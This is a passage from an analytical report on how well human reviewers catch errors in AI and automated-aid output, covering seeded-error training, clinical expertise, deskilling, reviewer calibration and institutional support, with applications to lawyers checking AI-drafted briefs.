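In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people that an automated aid could fail with letting them experience its failures. They recruited 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check it by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

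All the students were warned that the aid might fail and told to cross-check it. For half of them, it then worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it failed to report two of the ten faults in training, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly but failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice this fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced such failures in training.

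This is the clearest evidence that any of the four kinds of training raises a catch rate, and it has a proper comparison group. But the groups were so small that the percentages represent about eight people against two. The participants were students, and they were tested straight after the training, so the result does not show whether the benefit would last a month. The gap had also vanished by the time the aid missed another fault, when 22.2% of the warned students and 18.2% of the others failed to notice. This was presumably because the warned group had learned the same lesson from one real failure. The main benefit of seeded practice may therefore be that a reviewer's first failure happens where it does no harm. That would be valuable in law, where the first failure may end up in a filed brief and the lawyer may not learn of it for months, if at all.

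In its last mistake, the aid correctly raised an alarm but named the wrong fault, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with missing alarms had made students look for problems the aid did not report, but it had not made them more sceptical of its diagnoses. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper found the reverse. Bahner and colleagues recount that people who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did no more checking when the aid raised no alarm.

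Errors can be omissions, such as a missing alarm, or commissions, such as a false diagnosis. If the pattern holds in law, an associate who practises on briefs full of invented cases will get better at checking citations but no better at noticing that a relevant precedent is missing. A course would therefore have to include both kinds of error. A trainer can easily create an omission by deleting a controlling case from a sound memorandum.

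A habit of checking helps people catch errors but does not guarantee that they will. Students who spotted the false diagnosis had looked at 89% of the relevant readings for the earlier faults, against 49% for those who missed it. But a fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, and either misread or discounted the evidence. Similarly, a lawyer can open a case that does not support the point it is cited for, see the right names and a familiar phrase, and move on.

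In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with a similar aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. They concluded that failures affect people's later behaviour more strongly than trouble-free use does. This favours training staff for an afternoon with planted mistakes over giving them a month of supervised use. The obvious risk is that people who train on failures may later reject more correct output, especially if the trainer plants errors frequently. None of these experiments appears to have tested this.

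### Training in the profession itself

Researchers cannot randomly assign years of practice, so the evidence on professional expertise comes from comparing people who already have it with people who do not. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories that doctors use to grade suspicion of breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

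When the AI's suggestion was right, all three experience groups did about equally well, rating between 79.7% and 82.3% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to rate these mammograms correctly, but they still got more than half wrong. An employer who had observed the radiologists only when the system was right could not have told the groups apart.

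*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated and that the figures cannot be generalised directly to practice. Clinics would probably soon stop using a tool that gets 30% of its suggestions wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start established the system's credibility. This is the opposite of seeded-error training, and it resembles how most professionals first encounter a good tool.

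The knee experiment allows a similar comparison, with unaided readings as a baseline.

| Knee MRI experiment | Sports medicine specialists (9) | Trainees in the specialty (16) | Other orthopaedic clinicians (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 96.5% | 89.8% | 79.0% |
| Accuracy with AI | 98.2% | 96.2% | 95.5% |
| Correct readings that the AI turned into errors, per person | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.5 |

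The AI reduced the gap in accuracy between specialists and other clinicians from 17.5 points to 2.7. A hospital manager might reasonably infer that specialist knowledge had become much less important. But all three groups saw the same wrong suggestions, and the clinicians outside the specialty followed them into error nearly three times as often as the specialists did. Expertise that hardly showed in the average was still doing most of its work on the scans where the tool failed. (The specialists all came from one hospital, so something other than their training may have helped.)

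Experience does not protect people from every kind of mistake. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues reported in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had failed to flag, possibly because people stop looking after long use of a reliable system. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report in the radiology trade press, describes an experiment that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI wrongly marked a mammogram as clear, the median share of cancers they detected fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which limits how much knowing what a tumour looks like can help them.

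Lawyers face a version of this problem when a tool leaves out a precedent. Even a specialist who remembers the ruling will notice the gap only if she reads the draft looking for what is missing. Her professional training gives her the knowledge to do this, and practice on drafts with deliberate omissions might build the habit.

### Does using AI wear away the skill that review needs?

If catching the harder errors depends on professional skill, it matters whether people keep that skill once AI does the routine work. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that they would not. Colonoscopy provides the best-known modern test because clinics already record how well doctors perform. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can highlight suspicious areas on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which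 the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres began to use this software. The detection rate was 28.4% in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. Zhou (2025) summarised the study for American gastroenterologists in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, under a subtitle about whether AI could be "making us worse".

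A fall of six points, about a fifth of the original rate, is large enough to matter to patients. But this was an observational study with no comparison group of doctors who never received the software, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could have lowered the rate over the same months. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have become less attentive when the software was off, which would be easier to reverse. Lost skill and reduced attention would both weaken review, because a doctor looking for what the software missed has to search as carefully as if it were not there.

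Other colonoscopy research suggests that AI use does not erode skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the result "a reassuring signal". In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the records of six endoscopists and found that those who had learned with AI assistance did better in their later, independent work than those who had learned without it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, and a retrospective study cannot rule out that they differed in talent or teaching. Together, the studies do not establish that AI use erodes skill, but the Polish result is a good reason for hospitals to keep measuring unaided performance.

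The worry is that junior lawyers may never acquire the skill to review legal work. New associates have traditionally learned to recognise weak citations by checking hundreds of citations, and learned to research by writing memoranda that a senior lawyer heavily criticised. If a tool writes the memoranda, new associates must review a kind of work they have never done. An associate may not notice that a memorandum relies on the weaker of two lines of cases, because she never had to choose between them.

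The result from Orzeszko and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, but the two professions are hard to compare. Detection software puts a box around something on the screen, and the trainee decides what it is and continues the examination, so she gets a second opinion while still doing the task herself. A drafting tool can do the whole task. An associate is in a position like the trainee's if she researches the question first and then compares her answer with the tool's, but not if she starts from the finished draft. How a firm arranges the work may therefore matter more than whether it uses AI.

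This is an argument rather than a finding, because there seems to be no legal equivalent of the adenoma detection rate and no published measurement of whether associates who learned with AI are worse at catching its mistakes. A firm could measure this fairly cheaply by having each year's new associates check the same brief, seeded with errors, without AI, and keeping their scores.

### What the evidence supports for lawyers

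There is evidence for both seeded-error practice and professional expertise. Seeded-error practice was tested in a controlled comparison, but only with a couple of dozen students on a spacecraft simulator. The studies of expertise used practising clinicians and realistic images, but the researchers could not control who had expertise. A general AI literacy course has no comparable support, since the trials with trained physicians never included untrained ones. Warnings have the weakest record. Some people have made the very mistakes they were warned about, and in the spacecraft experiment a warning alone was much less effective than practice.

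Many papers recommend training without testing it. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews of the subject, found four that proposed education, clinician training or AI literacy among their remedies. These reviews generally presented these measures as recommendations or design principles and did not bring together evidence on whether they work. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice on a chatbot. Its introduction notes that empirical evaluation at this stage of training "remains limited".

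Research on law is further behind, and there appears to be no published trial that trains some lawyers or judges to check AI output, leaves others untrained and compares the share of errors each group catches. Medical results carry over only in part. An invented case should be easier to catch than a misgraded mammogram, with or without training, because a lawyer can look it up. But *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern, not yet directly tested, that fluent and assured language makes generated text more persuasive than it deserves to be. That would matter in law because lawyers work mostly with text.

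A useful trial would be fairly simple to design. Researchers could randomly assign associates to an AI literacy course, practice finding planted errors or no training, then give them all the same AI-written brief a few months later. The brief should cite invented cases and real cases that do not support the point, and omit at least one relevant authority. The researchers should count both the errors the associates catch and the sound work they reject. Until then, a firm with one afternoon for training would do better to have associates look for errors planted in its own AI tool's drafts than to book a lecture on how language models work.

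## Does digital confidence make review better or worse?

An associate who spends an afternoon looking for planted errors may come away with more skill, more confidence or both. Her employer will probably notice the confidence first, because she will volunteer for AI work and stop asking for help with the software. Whether that confidence makes her a better reviewer depends on what she is confident about and whether it is justified.

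### Confidence in what?

A reviewer can be confident in the tool, in her own professional judgement, or in her ability to handle digital systems. Suppose an AI memorandum gives a two-year deadline for a claim, but she remembers three years. If she is very confident in the tool, she will probably decide that her memory is wrong. If she is very confident in her legal judgement, she will probably keep the three years, which is a serious mistake if the legislature shortened the period last spring. Her digital confidence affects how she handles the conflict. If she has enough, she opens the tool's source, rephrases the question, and overwrites the draft if necessary. Otherwise, she may leave the draft alone because she thinks questioning software is other people's job.

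A hesitant lawyer may defer to the tool, or she may avoid it and do work by hand that the tool does well. Deference can reinforce itself. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites research by Chong and colleagues in which people often blamed themselves for bad results and kept relying on an AI system that performed poorly.

A confident lawyer may stop checking AI output. According to *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2023), people tend to be more confident in information that is easy to process, and more confident people may spend less time thinking and change their minds less often. Searching online can also inflate people's confidence in what they know. An AI memo is usually easy to read, so a lawyer may think she has checked it when she has only followed its reasoning. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology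 on Cognition* (2026) reports the same concern about fluent answers, especially for novices.

### What workers report about their own checking

In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues published a survey of 319 people who use generative AI in office work. Akgun and Toker (2026) summarise its results in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* The workers described 936 tasks they had done with AI. For each task, they rated their confidence in their own ability to do it without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the AI's output.

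Workers reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. General trust in generative AI did not predict critical thinking. These results are a good reason to measure these kinds of confidence separately, because a single question about "confidence with AI" would mix opposite effects.

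But the survey relied entirely on self-report. People who think of themselves as careful may well report both high self-confidence and a lot of critical thinking, whether or not they catch errors. Confidence in the AI may also be highest on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey is more useful for describing how the work has changed. *Critical Thinking with Generative AI* (2026) notes that, in the same survey, critical thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying information, integrating the AI's responses and overseeing the task.

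### Does knowing about AI help?

Horowitz and Kahn measured behaviour in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Each person decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with obscured pictures and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants gave an answer, received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then switch. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

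Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. Among people who received AI advice, the estimated chance of switching rose from 20% for those with the least background to a peak of 25%, then fell to 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, it rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. They interpret this as a beginner's problem, in which people with no background are wary, people with a little think they understand AI, and people with a lot know when to question it.

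This interpretation is plausible, but the switching rate doesn't measure how often people catch the AI's mistakes. Someone who switches only 16% of the time may be wisely ignoring bad advice or stubbornly ignoring good advice. An analysis in the appendix helps distinguish the two. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a wrong answer rose with AI background from about 50%, the rate expected by chance with two possible answers, to nearly 70%. People with more AI background therefore seem to have chosen better when to follow the AI, though this measure leaves out everyone who stuck with a wrong answer.

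The top of the curve also rests on few people, because the quiz was so hard that only 25 respondents got both questions completely right. The researchers compared people who already differed in background and did not teach anyone about AI. If lawyers follow the same curve, a short introduction could make a complete novice rely on a tool more, when her employer expected her to become more careful. The experiment does not establish that this would happen, but it is worth testing.

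Horowitz and Kahn also report that self-confident people switched less. They measured self-confidence by how many practice rounds a person got right, which is a measure of skill that the person had been told about. When the advice came from an AI, people with no correct practice answers switched over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. High scorers also responded more to how the AI was described, switching about 20% of the time when told it had been extensively tested and 16% when told it was still in testing. The description made little difference to low scorers. The high scorers' behaviour looks more like what an employer wants, and they had both some skill and accurate feedback about it.

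### People who overrate their own reasoning

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested whether people who overrate themselves use AI advice badly. In the study, 249 online participants answered logic questions with four possible answers. They answered each question alone, saw an AI system's answer, and could then change their own. The AI was right on four questions out of six. After each set of six, participants estimated how many they had got right.

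| First set of six questions | Underestimated their score | Estimated it accurately | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Took the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overrate themselves rely on AI too little. This fits the second row of figures but not the third, where the same people were the most likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. Their problem was apparently that they took advice at the wrong moments, not that they were generally reluctant to take it.

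However, the comparison is flawed because the researchers sorted people by subtracting their actual score from their estimate, then compared the groups' actual scores. If everyone guessed four out of six, anyone who scored three would be an overestimator and anyone who scored five would be an underestimator, even though they were all equally confident. Sorting people this way therefore creates part of the gap in every row, and how much can't be calculated from the published averages.

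A second result has the same problem. Some participants then worked through a tutorial that showed them their mistakes and gave them wrong AI advice on two of its four questions. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become overconfident or lost faith in the AI. But people selected for an unusually good or bad first score tend to score closer to the average next time, with or without a tutorial. The researchers compared these participants with their own earlier results, not with similar people who had not taken the tutorial. When they compared everyone in the second round, they found that the tutorial had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

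### Do AI users know how well they have done?

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used a task closer to law, with 20 logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. In the first of its two studies, 246 members of the public answered with help from ChatGPT-4o, which they had to consult at least once per question. They averaged 13.0 correct answers but thought they had got 16.5. An earlier, much larger group that had worked without AI averaged 9.5 correct answers.

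ChatGPT averaged 13.7 when the researchers ran it alone, so the participants did not raise the score on average. About 59% of participants described relying heavily on its answers, often by copying in the question and accepting the response.

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They averaged 82 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. If one right and one wrong answer from the same person were picked at random, she would be more confident in the right one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A professional with limited time will recheck the answers she feels least sure about. With confidence this weakly tied to accuracy, she would often recheck right answers and miss wrong ones.

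People with higher AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. This finding attracted attention, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. The study measured literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated themselves, and only the part on technical understanding was clearly associated with overestimation. The correlation was 0.21, or about 4% of the variation between people. The parts on critical appraisal and practical use showed no significant link. The correlation may simply reflect that some people rate both their literacy and their test performance generously. It doesn't show that teaching lawyers how AI works makes them worse judges of their own review.

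It is also unclear whether AI causes the overconfidence. In a second study, Fernandes and colleagues promised 452 people a small payment for accurate estimates of their scores and included a group without AI. Both groups still overestimated their scores by about four questions. ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by similar amounts. *Designing Against Deskilling*, a 2026 experiment, tested 704 participants in five groups, one of which had no AI. Every group underestimated its score on the final test, by between 0.5 and 0.9 of a question on average, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

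### What lawyers report about trust

Lawyers do not seem overconfident in AI. In a survey of more than 250 legal professionals that Paragon Legal reported in 2026, only one in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work, and 42% had little or no trust in it. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* reports that 67% had overridden or corrected AI output and that 58% would not feel comfortable submitting an AI-drafted document to a court or regulator. The survey covered in-house legal departments, according to ABA Journal's *Nearly half of in-house legal professionals report internal conflict because of AI*, so it provides little evidence about law firms or judges.

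The answers also vary greatly depending on who asks. In a survey by Ironclad, which sells contract software, 99% of general counsel and other legal leaders said they trusted the technology, the Akron Legal News reports. Ironclad and Paragon, which supplies companies with human lawyers, both have a commercial interest in the answer, and they asked different people different questions, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the profession's trust.

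Even an accurate measure of trust would not show how carefully lawyers review AI output. ABA Journal's *How much do legal leaders trust artificial intelligence in high-stakes decisions?* describes another Paragon survey, in which 36% of respondents had used AI-generated insights that they did not fully trust. Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance suggests that a sceptical lawyer may check no more than a trusting one.

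The 67% who reported correcting AI output is a more interesting figure because it concerns something people did, although it still depends on their memory. It doesn't establish that human review works, however. Suppose two lawyers each receive 100 AI summaries in a year, ten of them seriously wrong. One corrects nine of the ten and the other corrects one. Both belong in the 67%, though their catch rates are 90% and 10%. Asking how many corrections each had made would help only if someone also knew how many errors there were.

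Reviewers sometimes correct AI output that was not wrong. A lawyer may rewrite a sound paragraph because she dislikes its style, or replace a correct statement with an outdated rule she remembers from law school. Morae's *Only 33% of Legal Professionals Trust the Results of AI-Assisted Legal Work* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 850 senior legal professionals surveyed routinely rewrote AI output, but fewer than one in four felt equipped to evaluate what they might be missing. Morae, a legal services company, has an interest in the subject. Still, the low share who felt equipped may reflect good self-knowledge, since omissions are the hardest errors to see when reading the output.

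Regular use does not seem to settle the question either. LexisNexis' *Scaling up*, based on a mid-2026 survey of 543 UK legal professionals, reports that 94% had adopted AI and that concern about inaccurate output was, if anything, growing.

### Rejecting a tool that is right

Relying too little on AI is also an error. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of human judgement despite evidence that the advice should be followed. People lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, a well-known finding that He and colleagues recount. In law, a reviewer might dismiss a tool's correct warning that two clauses conflict because the tool misquoted a case last week. Her catch rate would not fall, but she would accept less of the tool's correct output, and the client would sign a contradictory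 contract.

Expertise does not guarantee good review. He and colleagues also cite research in which experts discounted algorithmic advice more than laypeople did. In another study they describe, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task expressed more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. A senior partner may therefore praise the firm's new tool but ignore its advice.

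People are not averse to algorithms in general, though. In the aircraft experiment, participants followed a human analyst more often than an AI when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but followed the AI more often when told the adviser was still in testing. Other experiments have found that people prefer algorithmic advice to human advice, especially on tasks that seem objective. One proposed remedy for aversion is to let users modify the algorithm's advice, as lawyers can already do when they edit a draft.

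Lawyers' low trust in the Paragon survey is not by itself evidence of algorithm aversion, because distrust is reasonable if the tool often leaves out something important, as many do. To distinguish aversion from prudence, a firm could give two groups of associates the same memorandum, telling one group that a colleague wrote it and the other that an AI tool did, and then explain the deception afterwards. If the second group rejects more of the correct statements without catching more of the wrong ones, the AI label is leading them to reject good work.

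### How an employer could measure calibration

Neither the hesitant lawyer nor the assured one has confidence that matches what they or the tool can do. More confidence may improve the hesitant lawyer's review but will probably worsen the assured one's. Digital confidence on its own is therefore a poor candidate for a capacity condition. Calibration, the match between a person's confidence and the relevant skill or performance, is a better one to test.

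A law firm could test this by giving reviewers AI-written briefs with deliberately planted errors. Before and during the exercise, the firm would ask each reviewer about all three kinds of confidence and compare her answers with the results.

| Confidence in | What to ask the reviewer | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | What share of these statements do you expect to be correct? | The share that are correct |
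| Her professional judgement | What share of the errors do you think you found? | Her catch rate |
| Her handling of digital systems | Could you trace a statement to its source and overrule the tool? | Whether she does both during the exercise |

In the earlier invented example, two reviewers checked a brief with 20 errors. A caught 16 and B caught 6. If each believes she found 80% of them, A is exactly right and B is off by 50 percentage points. B is then the more dangerous colleague, and no one could tell from her manner. If B instead says 30%, she is perfectly calibrated but still misses most of the errors. Her honesty is useful because she can ask for a second reader, but the firm needs to check her catch rate as well as her calibration.

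The reviewer should also rate her confidence in each statement she accepts. If she is as sure of the wrong ones as of the right ones, her ratings won't help her decide which to recheck, even if her overall estimate is accurate. The firm should score her estimates for invented cases and missing precedents separately, because she may judge her performance accurately on one but not the other. It should also include some briefs with no planted errors and some sound statements that look doubtful, or it will reward people for rejecting everything. Better calibration won't help an associate who spots an error but leaves it in because a partner approved the draft, since what she lacks is the authority to overrule that approval.

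One short test is not enough to rank people. If A catches 16 of 20 errors, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, even if all errors are equally hard. Several briefs spread over a year would give a better estimate and show whether her calibration holds when the tool changes. A firm that wants to know whether feedback improves calibration needs a comparison group that receives none, for the same reason that the tutorial results are hard to interpret.

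Firms can gather some of this evidence from ordinary work. A second lawyer could recheck a random sample of reviewed drafts without seeing the first lawyer's corrections. If the first lawyer corrected 12 real errors and the second finds 8 more, the first caught at most 60% of the errors, since both may have missed others.

None of the experiments here shows that better-calibrated professionals catch more errors. Perfect calibration may not be ideal, because a lawyer who slightly underrates herself will check a little too much, which usually does less harm than filing a false statement. To settle the question, researchers need to compare reviewers with similar legal skill but different calibration. If the better-calibrated reviewers catch no more errors and reject at least as much sound work, employers should spend their training money on legal skill instead of calibration.

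## What must an institution provide for review to work?

A skilled reviewer who knows she has probably missed half the errors in a brief may still be unable to do much about it without her employer's help. She needs time to review the brief again, the authority to hold it back, access to the sources it cites, and information about where the AI tool tends to fail. She also needs to know that objecting will not damage her career. An employer can provide some of these forms of institutional support without the others.

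### Time and the verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, who teaches law at the University of Auckland, argues that checking AI output can use up most of the time the AI saved. He points out that a language model has no grasp of whether a statement is true, that its user can't see how it arrived at an answer, and that lawyers owe courts strict duties of honesty. He therefore proposes that any gain in efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need for manual checking, so the tool often has negligible net value. In a shorter article, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he calls this a hypothesis.

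An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off. An AI tool saves a lawyer five hours on a brief with 40 citations, and each citation takes six minutes to check. Checking them all takes four hours, so she still saves one hour. Now suppose that two of the citations are false, that she picks which ones to check at random, and that she recognises a false citation whenever she checks it.

| Citations checked, of 40 | Time spent checking | Time the tool still saves | Chance of filing at least one false citation |
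|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 4 hours | 94% |
| 20 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 76% |
| 30 | 3 hours | 2 hours | 44% |
| 39 | 3 hours 54 minutes | 1 hour 6 minutes | 5% |
| 40 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 0% |

If she checks ten of the 40 citations, she has a 10 in 40 chance of picking a particular false one, and then a 9 in 39 chance that the other is among her remaining nine picks. She catches both only about 6% of the time. An employer who allows one hour for checking keeps four of the five hours saved, but nearly every brief like this one goes to court with at least one false citation. More skill wouldn't help, because the example assumes that she never misjudges a citation she checks.

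She can do better if her employer gives her time to check every citation whenever she finds a false one. Ten random checks have a 44% chance of finding at least one false citation. If she then checks all the rest, the chance of filing a false citation falls from 94% to 56%, and the average checking time rises to about two hours and 20 minutes. She could also start by looking up whether each case exists, which might take a minute per citation, or 40 minutes in total. That would expose every invented case, but it would miss real cases that don't support the point they are cited for.

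Software can take over some of this work. According to LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*, Yuvaraj doubts that automated checking removes the burden, because the checker may have the same flaws as the tool. That is too pessimistic about invented cases, since looking up a case number in a database doesn't require a language model. His doubt is better justified for misdescribed cases. Liu and colleagues report that their best system scored 68.8% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of warnings that were right. They also found that misrepresented content was the hardest error for every system to detect.

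*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique on the Canadian legal site Slaw, objects that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take. It also argues that lawyers have always had to verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a mediocre draft is faster than starting from nothing. A commenter replied that a lawyer can spend a long time searching for a case that doesn't exist, a problem that textbooks and case indexes don't create.

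The disagreement partly depends on what the lawyer would have done without AI. In the example, she would have had to read the 40 cases even if she had found them herself. If the five hours saved already include that reading, her net gain is one hour. If they cover only drafting, checking the tool's citations replaces that reading, and the gain is closer to five. Nobody seems to have measured which is more typical.

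The paradox is weakest for tasks whose results are easy to check. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) describes verification as light work for low-stakes tasks and heavy work for core legal tasks, but high-stakes results can sometimes be easy to check too. Suppose a tool searches a 300-page lease for a clause that lets the landlord end it early, and reports one on page 212. The tenant's business may depend on that clause, yet her lawyer can confirm it in a minute. If the tool reports that there is no such clause, the lawyer has to read all 300 pages to be sure.

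Yuvaraj claims only that the net value is "often" negligible, which allows for such cases. The claim would be more convincing for legal research, where an omission can go unnoticed, than for drafting and document review in general. When checking takes a lot of work, Williams suggests that lawyers break the task into parts and use the tool only for those where they know its limits and can verify the result.

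### A second per decision

Some employers have allowed far less time than an hour per brief. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flagged claims for tests or treatments the company didn't accept for the patient's diagnosis. Company doctors signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

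That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At six minutes per claim, the same work would have taken 30,000 hours. The doctors had medical training and the formal power to refuse to sign, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to read a patient's file.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for routine procedures. It also said that the process doesn't deny anyone care, because it happens after treatment. These points bear on how much harm the system did, although a patient whose claim is denied may still owe the bill. They don't show that the doctors reviewed anything. A doctor couldn't apply medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, and if the list of accepted treatments was reliable enough not to need any, the doctor's signature added nothing.

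Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in 2023. In 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### Authority and the cost of using it

A claims handler whose software only lets her add a comment has no authority to overturn the system's output. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk category by adding a person who can't in practice overturn its output.

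An employer can also give a reviewer full authority to reject recommendations but make that authority hard to use. Suppose she needs two minutes to accept a recommendation but 20 to reject one, because she must explain each rejection in writing. If her manager ranks staff by the number of cases they close, she will look slow for reviewing carefully.

Another ProPublica report, from 2024, describes more direct pressure. Debby Day, a former medical director at Cigna, said her managers had pushed her to review cases faster and threatened to fire her. Much of her work involved checking nurses' recommendations, and she said she had found mistakes in them. Cigna responded that it expected doctors to review cases thoroughly and independently. This is one person's account, and it concerns human recommendations, but an employer could set the same productivity targets for reviewing AI output.

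No experiment appears to have varied the penalty for objecting and measured how many AI errors professionals let through. A realistic one would be hard to run because study participants don't risk their jobs. Protection for objectors therefore has the least direct evidence of any part of institutional support, although the reasoning for it is easy to accept.

### Sources and information about errors

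A reviewer needs the cited source itself, because a tool's summary of a case may repeat the mistake she is looking for. Free legal databases only partly meet this need. Liu and colleagues note that public collections often lack official page numbers, so neither a person nor a program can use them to confirm that a quotation is on the cited page. Reviewers with a commercial subscription can make this check.

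A reviewer also needs to know which sources to check first. Williams divides the risk of a tool into how often it fails, how much harm a failure does, and how likely someone is to catch the failure in time. Existing studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail, but not how much harm the errors do or how easily reviewers detect them. Williams examined the rules, policies and reports that govern AI in New York's courts and found repeated requests for this kind of information. He argues that legal institutions, lacking it, have relied on six substitutes.

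Written policies, the most familiar form of institutional support, require reviewers to verify the output but don't specify how much checking is needed for a given tool and task. Private pilots produce some evidence, but a firm typically tries the tool on whatever documents are at hand and doesn't publish the results. Human review catches some errors and misses others, but review alone doesn't show how many of each. Institutions also recommend specialists, but these specialists have no established body of evidence to consult.

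Local measurement means that each organisation runs its own tests. A New York State Bar Association report directs providers of legal services to establish their own error rates, and one New York judge improvised tests of an AI tool while deciding a case. Williams objects that such tests are small, that everyone does them differently, and that the work falls on those least equipped for it. Institutions can also provide training, which is cheap and easy to document, but instructors who tell lawyers to learn a tool's limitations can't give them its error rates.

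Williams argues that useful evidence would be shared, lasting and specific to a task, and that each substitute for it lacks at least one of these qualities. This is persuasive for policies and private pilots but less so for human review, which can generate evidence if an employer records reviewers' corrections and has someone recheck a sample. The results would cover only that employer's tool and would become outdated as the tool changed, but they would be more useful to the employer's reviewers than a published average for a different product.

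Error rates would help a reviewer decide how to spend her time. If a tool invents 2% of its citations and the errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has a 55% chance of containing at least one invented case, so she has to look up all of them. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is about 4%. She would still have reason to look them up before filing, since that is quick, but she might spend most of her time checking whether the cases support the argument.

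Lawyers already have such evidence for one kind of software. In large lawsuits, technology-assisted review picks out the relevant documents from a collection, and people label a sample so that the parties can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. American courts have accepted this for over a decade. Williams explains that the method works because the collection is fixed, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate.

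He argues that generated documents lack these features, which is true of a brief as a whole and especially of what it omits. But a brief's citations are a fixed set, and each cited case either exists or doesn't, so the same sampling method would work for invented cases.

### Failures where safeguards existed

Several recent failures happened at institutions that had already provided some of this support. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees, both sides filed briefs that cited cases invented by AI. The *Sanctions Order* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi describes what each of the four lawyers did.

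The city's lead lawyer was a partner in a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to independently verify the output of its AI research software. Most of the professional courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. The court also found that she knew the software wasn't designed to produce Mississippi case law. She used it for a Mississippi case anyway and didn't verify the authorities it gave her.

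Williams cites *Withers* to show that a policy can tell lawyers to verify without telling them how much. But the lawyer in that case verified nothing, so a more exact instruction would probably not have helped. She even knew that the tool didn't cover the state in question, which is one piece of the task-specific information that Williams wants lawyers to have.

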